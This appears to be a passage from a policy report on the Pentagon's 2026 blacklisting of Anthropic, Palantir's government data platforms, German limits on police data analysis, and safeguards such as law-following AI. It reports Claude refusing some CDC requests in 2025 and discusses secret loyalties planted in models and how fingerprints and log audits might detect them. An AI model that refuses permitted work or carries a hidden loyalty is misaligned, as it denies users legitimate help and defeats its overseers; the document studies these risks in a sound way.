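On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also raised the opposite possibility, treating Claude as essential to national security and using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply it without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

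### The government's response

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

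The day after the president's order, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Around ten agencies began to cut it off within a week. Lin later found the order unlawful, so this is also evidence of how quickly officials will carry out an unlawful order when the immediate harm falls on a company and the legal problem is not obvious.

| Measure | What it did | Latest ruling |
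|---|---|---|
| The president's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it in August 2026 |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Barred them from any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to the military | Lin blocked it in August 2026 |
| Designation under a procurement law for national security systems | Kept Anthropic out of contracts for those systems | Lin struck it down in August 2026 |
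| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Kept Claude out of the department's supply chain | An appeals court upheld it in September 2026 |

The department's written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

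Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. By then, neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Officials were also discussing working with the company on a newer model, Mythos, and Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but not that it could try to cut a critic off from everyone else who worked with the military.

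The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on 25 September, in a case that concerned only the 2018 law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

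The two courts were partly worried about different things. Lin considered whether Anthropic could switch Claude off inside a military system and found that it couldn't. Katsas worried that the model itself might refuse a task. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the Pentagon tests every model before using it, so it has a chance to find such refusals in advance. The courts do directly disagree about retaliation.

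The law in Lin's case defines the risk as sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law refers to "any person", so the 2018 law is easier to apply to an American company. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the appeals judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because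 the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to base a forecast on.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for its model Grok on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

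*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI accepts all lawful purposes but will run its models in the cloud, with its own safety filters and staff who hold security clearances. After criticism, OpenAI added that the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" weakens this limit, because an agency can collect a lot of information about citizens while looking for someone else. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. But if the filters work as OpenAI describes, the company may be able to stop some misuse, whereas Anthropic could only object if it found out.

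In early March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change took about seven months, about a month longer than the department had allowed.

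Rival companies told ICE they would need 18 to 24 months to replace Palantir's case-management system. A language model is much easier to replace than the platform it runs on, because the platform holds the links between records, the permissions and the saved analysis. A refusal by Palantir would therefore hurt the government far more than Anthropic's did.

The Pentagon has since become even less dependent on any one AI company. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added Grok and ChatGPT to Google's Gemini on its AI portal at the end of August. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers is sensible purchasing, and critics of vendor lock-in usually recommend it, but it makes refusal less effective. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing an improper request,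 independently of the others. A government with one supplier would be refused half the time, but a government with three would be refused by all of them only one time in eight.

Suppliers do not decide independently, because each can see what happened to Anthropic. The company says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. It has also warned that other American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic survived, and in November it completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have been able to risk refusing.

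Refusal could still spread among these firms' employees. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers did too. Rozenshtein also filed one, so he has taken a side in the dispute.

### Objections from former Palantir employees

Since Palantir is so hard to replace, its engineers have more power to obstruct improper use of its software than almost anyone else outside government. Few have objected in public. Juan Sebastián Pinto, who worked there as a content strategist until late 2022, published an essay in February 2025 criticising the use of the company's tools in Gaza and in deportations. He told the US public radio network NPR that Palantir claimed to support civil rights and free speech while helping "an administration that is challenging democracy in new ways". In May 2025, thirteen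 former employees made similar criticisms in an open letter.

Pinto said people usually sign a promise not to disparage Palantir before they leave, though he had not signed one. Such a promise can keep someone from talking to a reporter, but it would not normally stop them from reporting a crime to the authorities. An agency that moves work from its own staff to a contractor may therefore be giving it to people who are less free to criticise that work in public.

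The investor Paul Graham asked Palantir to commit publicly not to build products that help the government violate citizens' constitutional rights. Ted Mabrey, a Palantir executive, replied that the company had "made this promise so many ways from Sunday". Graham was not satisfied and asked whether Palantir would act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who helped avert a nuclear war. Palantir's work for ICE has grown considerably since then, so the objections have not visibly changed what it sells. They did give outsiders a rare account from former employees.

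### Who should have the last word

Many people who dislike the government's treatment of Anthropic might still not want the company to decide what the military may do, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, said a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

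This argument is strongest against a proposal Anthropic reportedly made. According to Michael, its leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since the alternative was a flat ban. But it would have let unelected executives rule on a particular operation while it was under way.

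The argument is much weaker against the limits themselves. Anthropic stated them openly before the department signed up, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company gains little control over a government by refusing some uses of its model if the government can switch suppliers in seven months. A hidden loyalty built into the model would be far more dangerous, because the government would not know it needed to switch.

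An "all lawful uses" clause is also less democratic than it sounds, because the executive decides first what is lawful and a court may correct it much later. Officials shared tax addresses with ICE, opened personnel files to DOGE and ran voters through the new SAVE system. Judges later found all three unlawful, although the SAVE ruling is under appeal and the system is running again. A supplier bound by such a clause would have had little ground to refuse any of this work at the time.

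## Legal and technical safeguards and what each would have stopped

By the time a judge rules that an agency shared records unlawfully, the agency has usually been using them for months. Most proposed safeguards are meant to work before that point. Lawyers and AI researchers want to limit which records agencies may join, put conditions on what agencies buy, design AI systems to refuse some requests, and give outsiders the means to inspect and sue.

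Three cases from 2025 offer a test of these safeguards: ELITE, the map that immigration officers use to find people to arrest; the new SAVE, which checks whole voter rolls for non-citizens; and DOGE's access to federal personnel files. None of them clearly helped anyone stay in office, but a safeguard that would not have stopped them would probably not stop a president who used the same records to hold on to power.

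### Germany's test for police data analysis

Germany has an unusually detailed rule on how far police may go in analysing joined records. Police in the state of Hesse used hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's Gotham, thousands of times a year to search databases that had been separate. Hamburg had a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it. On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against both laws. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises its reasoning.

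The judges began with purpose limitation. Police may reuse data fairly freely if the same authority uses it for the same task and to protect the same interests. If the purpose is new, the judges ask whether the law would have let the police collect the data afresh for it. This is probably stricter than the American rule on routine uses, which requires only that the new purpose be "compatible" with the old one.

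They then treated the analysis as a separate intrusion, even if the police hold every record lawfully. Software can reveal connections nobody had noticed and "come close to developing a full profile" of a person. The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the kind and amount of data, the method, the error rate, and how easily someone can retrace the links the software made. A more serious intrusion requires a graver threat to justify it.

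| What the law lets the software do | What must be at stake | How strong the grounds must be |
|---|---|---|
| Far-reaching analysis, with few limits on data or methods | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb or liberty | A sufficiently identifiable danger |
| Less intrusive analysis | Interests of at least considerable weight | An identifiable danger |
| Less intrusive analysis | Particularly weighty interests | Something less than an identifiable danger may do |
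| Analysis that reveals no more than police could realistically have found by slower means | Whatever purpose limitation allows | Purpose limitation alone may be enough |

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a federal bill on police data analysis, indicates what "identifiable danger" means. Facts must suggest that a person will commit an offence of a broadly known kind within a foreseeable time.

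The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they let police search almost unlimited data, by any method, even without such a danger. The judges said they had to assess everything the laws allowed, including uses that depended on future technology. This principle is useful while AI is improving quickly, because a vague law can become much more dangerous without any change to its text.

The last row of the table seems compatible with the argument that slowness protects people. Under that row, software that merely saves time needs little more than purpose limitation, but this covers only what police could "realistically" have found without the software. Collecting records on 11,000 people by hand would take one clerk about 100 years, so a search on that scale would probably not qualify.

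### What German legislators did next

The court voided Hamburg's law at once. It let Hesse keep using its platform until 30 September 2023, with conditions. Officers had to suspect a particularly serious crime, expect similar ones to follow, and explain in writing why the data would help. They also had to exclude any data from phone taps, bugged homes or undercover agents.

The judgment did not stop the platforms from spreading. According to Verfassungsblog's *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (2026), it set off a wave of new state and federal legislation. The court had already ruled on security agencies' data powers nearly three dozen times, and as before it asked for improvements instead of banning the method. Euro Security reported that Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for the state's analysis system, VeRA, and said parliament would hear the results of an outside institute's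 review of the source code.

Hesse's replacement law is now before the same court. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, discusses the law's vague terms, whether anyone can audit the system, and avoidable dependence on suppliers in its submission to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026).

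The German federal government presented its own proposals on 29 April 2026, according to a Bundestag paper. Under the main bill, the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) could merge and analyse data if it suspected a serious crime or had facts suggesting one was coming. The software could not connect directly to the internet or to registers outside policing, and officials could not base a decision that seriously harmed someone solely on the automated analysis. The American Privacy Act contains no provisions this specific.

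However, the same bill lets the BKA add records from "targeted" queries of other government registers, including automated queries. If software can run thousands of these, the ban on a direct connection offers much less protection. A BKA official qualified to be a judge could approve the analysis, so no actual judge would need to see the request. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) makes the same criticism of a companion bill on criminal procedure and finds its thresholds too low.

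Other critics object to how the data is merged and stored before any search. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging the files puts victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no limits on storage. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislators have made so little use of the court's advice on reducing the intrusion, especially by choosing which records to include.

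The civil-rights group GFF (2026) complained that the draft did not protect police data from leaks or misuse and that it let private companies train AI on the data. The bill that went to parliament in May does require the BKA to log access and keep out unauthorised users, but only in general terms. Rohrbach (2026) adds in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills leave open how people can effectively challenge an analysis in court.

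Experts at a parliamentary hearing in September were split over new digital investigative powers, with views ranging from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). A month later, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. By mid-November, parliament had passed a separate reform giving the intelligence services new AI powers. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, say its drafters used a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" to excuse themselves from established legal requirements. They also think the domestic service deserves closer control than the foreign one. That seems right for preventing entrenchment, because the domestic service watches the country's own political movements.

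Police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act, according to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026). But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

Germany's experience is mixed evidence for this kind of safeguard. The court required legislators to specify when police may analyse joined records, whereas American agencies mostly decide this for themselves. But Hesse's law dated from 2018, so its police had this power for more than four years before the court restricted it.

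### American bills on data

Senator Ron Wyden and three colleagues introduced the Privacy Act Modernization Act in 2025. The bill would close gaps in American law by widening the definition of protected records, restricting disclosures between agencies and strengthening people's right to sue.

Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, police have generally needed a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from the phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop these purchases. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. Bills that have not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

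A ban on buying data would not have affected SAVE or the personnel files, because the government already held those records. It would probably have had little effect on ELITE, since officers can usually get a home address without a warrant. It would matter more if officials wanted to buy location data to find out whom a critic meets.

Reforming the Privacy Act could do more, but the Act now covers only citizens and permanent residents. Unless Congress also extends that coverage, the Act will not protect many of the people on ELITE's map.

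Rozenshtein also proposes that emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. This would help when officials cite a crisis to justify joining records, although none of the three test cases depended on a declared emergency.

### Approval, several suppliers and a way out

Congress could intervene before an agency buys or switches on a system. Rozenshtein suggests requiring congressional authorisation for "high-capability" AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should approve individual systems for particular functions. Under that approach, an agency with approval to use software on smuggling cases could not use it to check voters.

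A committee that spent an hour on each of the 3,611 AI uses in the federal inventory would need about 90 forty-hour weeks, so Congress would have to exempt most of them from review. It would also have to avoid choosing which systems to review by how advanced their AI is, because SAVE can cause harm with ordinary record matching. A better trigger might be whether a system joins records from several agencies on more than, say, a million people.

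Approval also depends on who controls Congress. In 2025 the president's party held both houses and might well have approved ELITE. But ICE would still have had to explain the app in public before the vote. Instead, most of what people know about it comes from a leaked guide and court testimony.

Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers, but a purchasing office could easily miss the condition that they not all design their products with the same company's AI. Buying from three drone manufacturers that share such an AI offers little protection, because a loyalty hidden in it could reach every drone. The advice is harder to apply to data platforms, because an agency cannot divide one joined file among three suppliers without copying it or separating the data again.

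A more practical safeguard would be to make suppliers prove that agencies can switch to a competitor. Before signing a contract, an agency could require the supplier to export a sample of the records, with their links, permissions and saved analysis, and require that a competitor load it successfully. The agency could repeat the test each year. This would not have stopped ICE from using ELITE, but it would make it easier for a later government to get rid of a platform.

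Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, wants open systems that independent experts can check and that are subject only to European law. Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain that police may choose something else because their own computer systems have grown complicated over many years, they are under pressure to analyse more data faster, and companies like Palantir can offer a finished product.

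### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Law-following AI would refuse unlawful instructions, even from its own operator. O'Keefe developed the idea with Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only as far as the law allows, and that the law should impose duties on the agents directly. Earlier proposals often relied on programmers to translate statutes into code, which is less necessary now that models can read and reason about the statutes.

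Forethought proposes writing similar rules into model specs, the descriptions of intended behaviour that developers train models to follow. These rules would require more than obeying the law, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. A model would refuse to help plant secret loyalties in other models, and government AI would not serve partisan interests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already prohibits it from helping anyone seize illegitimate control over society. But Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so how a specialised government version would behave remains open.

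Outsiders would also need to know that the model an agency runs is the one they tested. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's internal numbers. If someone alters those numbers, the fingerprint changes. Auditors could keep the original fingerprint in several safe places and compare it with that of the running model. A match would show that nobody had altered the model since the test, but it would not reveal a loyalty planted earlier. To look for that, auditors would need access to the data and software used to train the model.

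Refusals will miss some abuses because each request can look innocent on its own. Suppose an official asks for the addresses of 200 critics, one per session. No single request gives the model much reason to refuse, but someone who reviewed the logs together could see the pattern. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep and review logs as well as train models to refuse. It also suggests that AI should alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup.

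O'Keefe and colleagues raise similar ideas as research questions, asking whether government AI could report wrongdoing to Congress, send committees updates in real time, and comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders. An automatic check might have caught some of the Medicaid records that the health agency sent to ICE despite a judge's order. But staff would have had to send every file through it, and ICE passed that data to Palantir in an ordinary chat.

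The IRS could have used law-following AI to check each of ICE's 1.28 million address requests and reject those with missing or obviously false details. This would have restored, at very little cost, the individual review that the agency skipped.

### What obeying the law means

That example is easy because the statute lists what a request must contain, but SAVE is much harder. Suppose that in May 2025 an AI agent at the Social Security Administration had received an order to start answering queries about voters. The government's lawyers would have told it that this was legal. A judge later ruled that it was illegal, and the courts still have not reached a final decision.

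Forethought considers three ways to train a model for unclear cases, and finds a danger in each:

- The model could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. But the authors might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- It could predict how a committee or court would rule. But if judges baselessly claimed the powers of the president and Congress, human soldiers would probably ignore them, while an AI trained to defer completely would obey.
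- It could decide for itself which reading is reasonable. But someone might persuade it to accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Forethought's firmest advice is to test models on a vast number of edge cases, including absurd ones, before anyone depends on them.

An agency would probably tell its model to follow the agency's own lawyers, which would make the model no more independent than they are. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, needs reform to keep it from approving harmful uses of AI in biased opinions.

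A partial answer would be for the model to wait for a court ruling before taking irreversible actions when the law is unsettled. It could prepare a transfer of millions of records to another agency, for example, but not send them until the court had ruled. This would delay the government even when its legal position turned out to be right. A president could also object that Congress cannot constitutionally make the executive's own AI refuse presidential orders. Rozenshtein hopes courts will hold that the Constitution allows Congress to regulate executive AI, but the Supreme Court has recently strengthened the president's control over the executive branch.

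### Overseers who can get the records

Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to see classified systems, but he warns that agencies may capture the people who oversee them. After the dismissals of inspectors general in 2025, a more obvious danger is that a president would remove this one too.

That is a reason to put more of the expertise in Congress. Rozenshtein would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until legislators stopped funding it in 1995. He would also give courts access to their own AI experts.

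Experts still need the records. Congress could require each data platform to send GAO a copy of its audit log automatically, so that GAO doesn't spend another 18 months asking for records. To hide a search, an agency would then have to tamper with the system or openly break the law, and either is riskier than ignoring a written request.

Auditors who checked only a random sample of those logs could easily miss political searches. If officers made a million searches a year and 100 were political, a random sample of 1,000 entries would have about a 10% chance of including even one political search (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Auditors would do much better to compare every entry with a list of candidates, judges, journalists and protest organisers. But anyone who wanted to target those people could use the list too, so the auditors would need strict rules for protecting it.

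### Paying the people affected

O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether people should be able to claim damages when the government uses AI to violate their rights. The Privacy Act already allows damages in some cases, but the Supreme Court held in 2012 that they cover only financial loss. If DOGE staff read a federal worker's medical file, the worker would usually get no damages for the distress.

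Tax law is more generous. It sets minimum damages of $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, although the government owes nothing if it misread the confidentiality law in good faith. If courts awarded that minimum for all 47,289 addresses that the IRS matched for ICE, the government would owe more than $47 million. The IRS shared the addresses despite that risk. Any damages would come from the Treasury rather than from the officials who approved the sharing, so those officials have little personal reason to stop. To deter them, Congress would need to reconsider their immunity as well as the size of the award.

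### The safeguards applied to the three cases

The table gives the most likely effect of each safeguard if it had been in force at the start of 2025.

| Safeguard | ELITE | New SAVE | Personnel files |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-style limits on data analysis | Prevented | Delayed | Delayed |
| Congress's approval before purchase | Delayed | No effect | No effect |
| Law-following AI | No effect | No effect | No effect |
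| Auditors with their own copy of the logs | Only exposed | Only exposed | Only exposed |
| Fixed damages for unlawful disclosure | Only exposed | Only exposed | Only exposed |

German-style limits would help most against ELITE because they would change what the law allows. The app shows everyone with an "immigration nexus" in a chosen area, while the German test would require facts about a serious threat. In the other two cases, judges found that agencies had broken existing laws, though the SAVE ruling is under appeal. A stricter law there would mainly have helped the plaintiffs win an early injunction.

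Law-following AI scores badly because people, not AI agents, made the important decisions. DOGE's staff used administrator accounts, and DHS says the language models in ELITE only extract addresses. This safeguard's score could change more than any other as agencies give such work to AI agents.

Exposure would have helped more in some cases than the table suggests. DHS staff recorded in a July 2025 review that the new SAVE did not comply with the Privacy Act. If outside auditors had had access to that review, they could have warned states that were still uploading their voter rolls. Lawsuits for damages would also have exposed abuses, but more slowly, by forcing agencies to hand over evidence.

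### Vetoes, secrecy and removal

A president can veto any of these laws. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they would need Republican votes to override.

Committee chairs can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and ask GAO for audits without the president's signature. Congress can also put conditions in spending bills. A president can veto those bills, but would then have to do without the money until the two sides agreed.

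Rozenshtein warns that the executive could use classification to keep AI systems away from overseers. This is a serious problem for military and intelligence systems, but a weaker objection to safeguards for civilian records, because overseers had plenty of trouble with ELITE, SAVE and the personnel files even though these were not classified. Congress could start with unclassified systems while it works out how to inspect classified ones.

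Narrow interpretation is likely to be a more common problem. The rules for high-impact AI did not protect people from ELITE, because DHS decided the app was not high-impact. Rozenshtein also expects that officials who must approve an AI's decisions may come to approve them without scrutiny. Legislators can make both harder by basing when the rules apply on something outsiders can count, such as the number of people in a database, and by letting a court review any exemption.

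Strict limits could also deprive the government of useful abilities. The German judges accepted that data analysis can uncover signs of serious crimes that police would otherwise miss. But their test would probably have allowed the search that might have found two of the September 11 hijackers, since intelligence officials already suspected a plot and had partial names. It would also allow simple matching, such as checking payments against a list of deaths. It would restrict open-ended searches for suspicious patterns in everybody's records much more, so some real fraud or terrorism would go undetected.

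The most difficult objection is that the people bound by a safeguard may be able to remove it. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that people seeking power could drop these protections when they become inconvenient. Events since 2025 support this. President Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government, and the Pentagon replaced Claude when Anthropic kept its limits on Claude's use.

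Forethought replies that one leader cannot remove every safeguard alone, and that some leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. The first point is true of a log that GAO already holds, but a president can order an agency to replace a model spec. The second point is plausible but hard to test.

Forethought also argues that even powerful people have reason to want these protections while they do not know who will end up in charge. American politicians are in roughly that position now, because neither party can be sure of winning the presidency in November 2028. The winner will control files containing the tax, health and voter records of the losing party's members.
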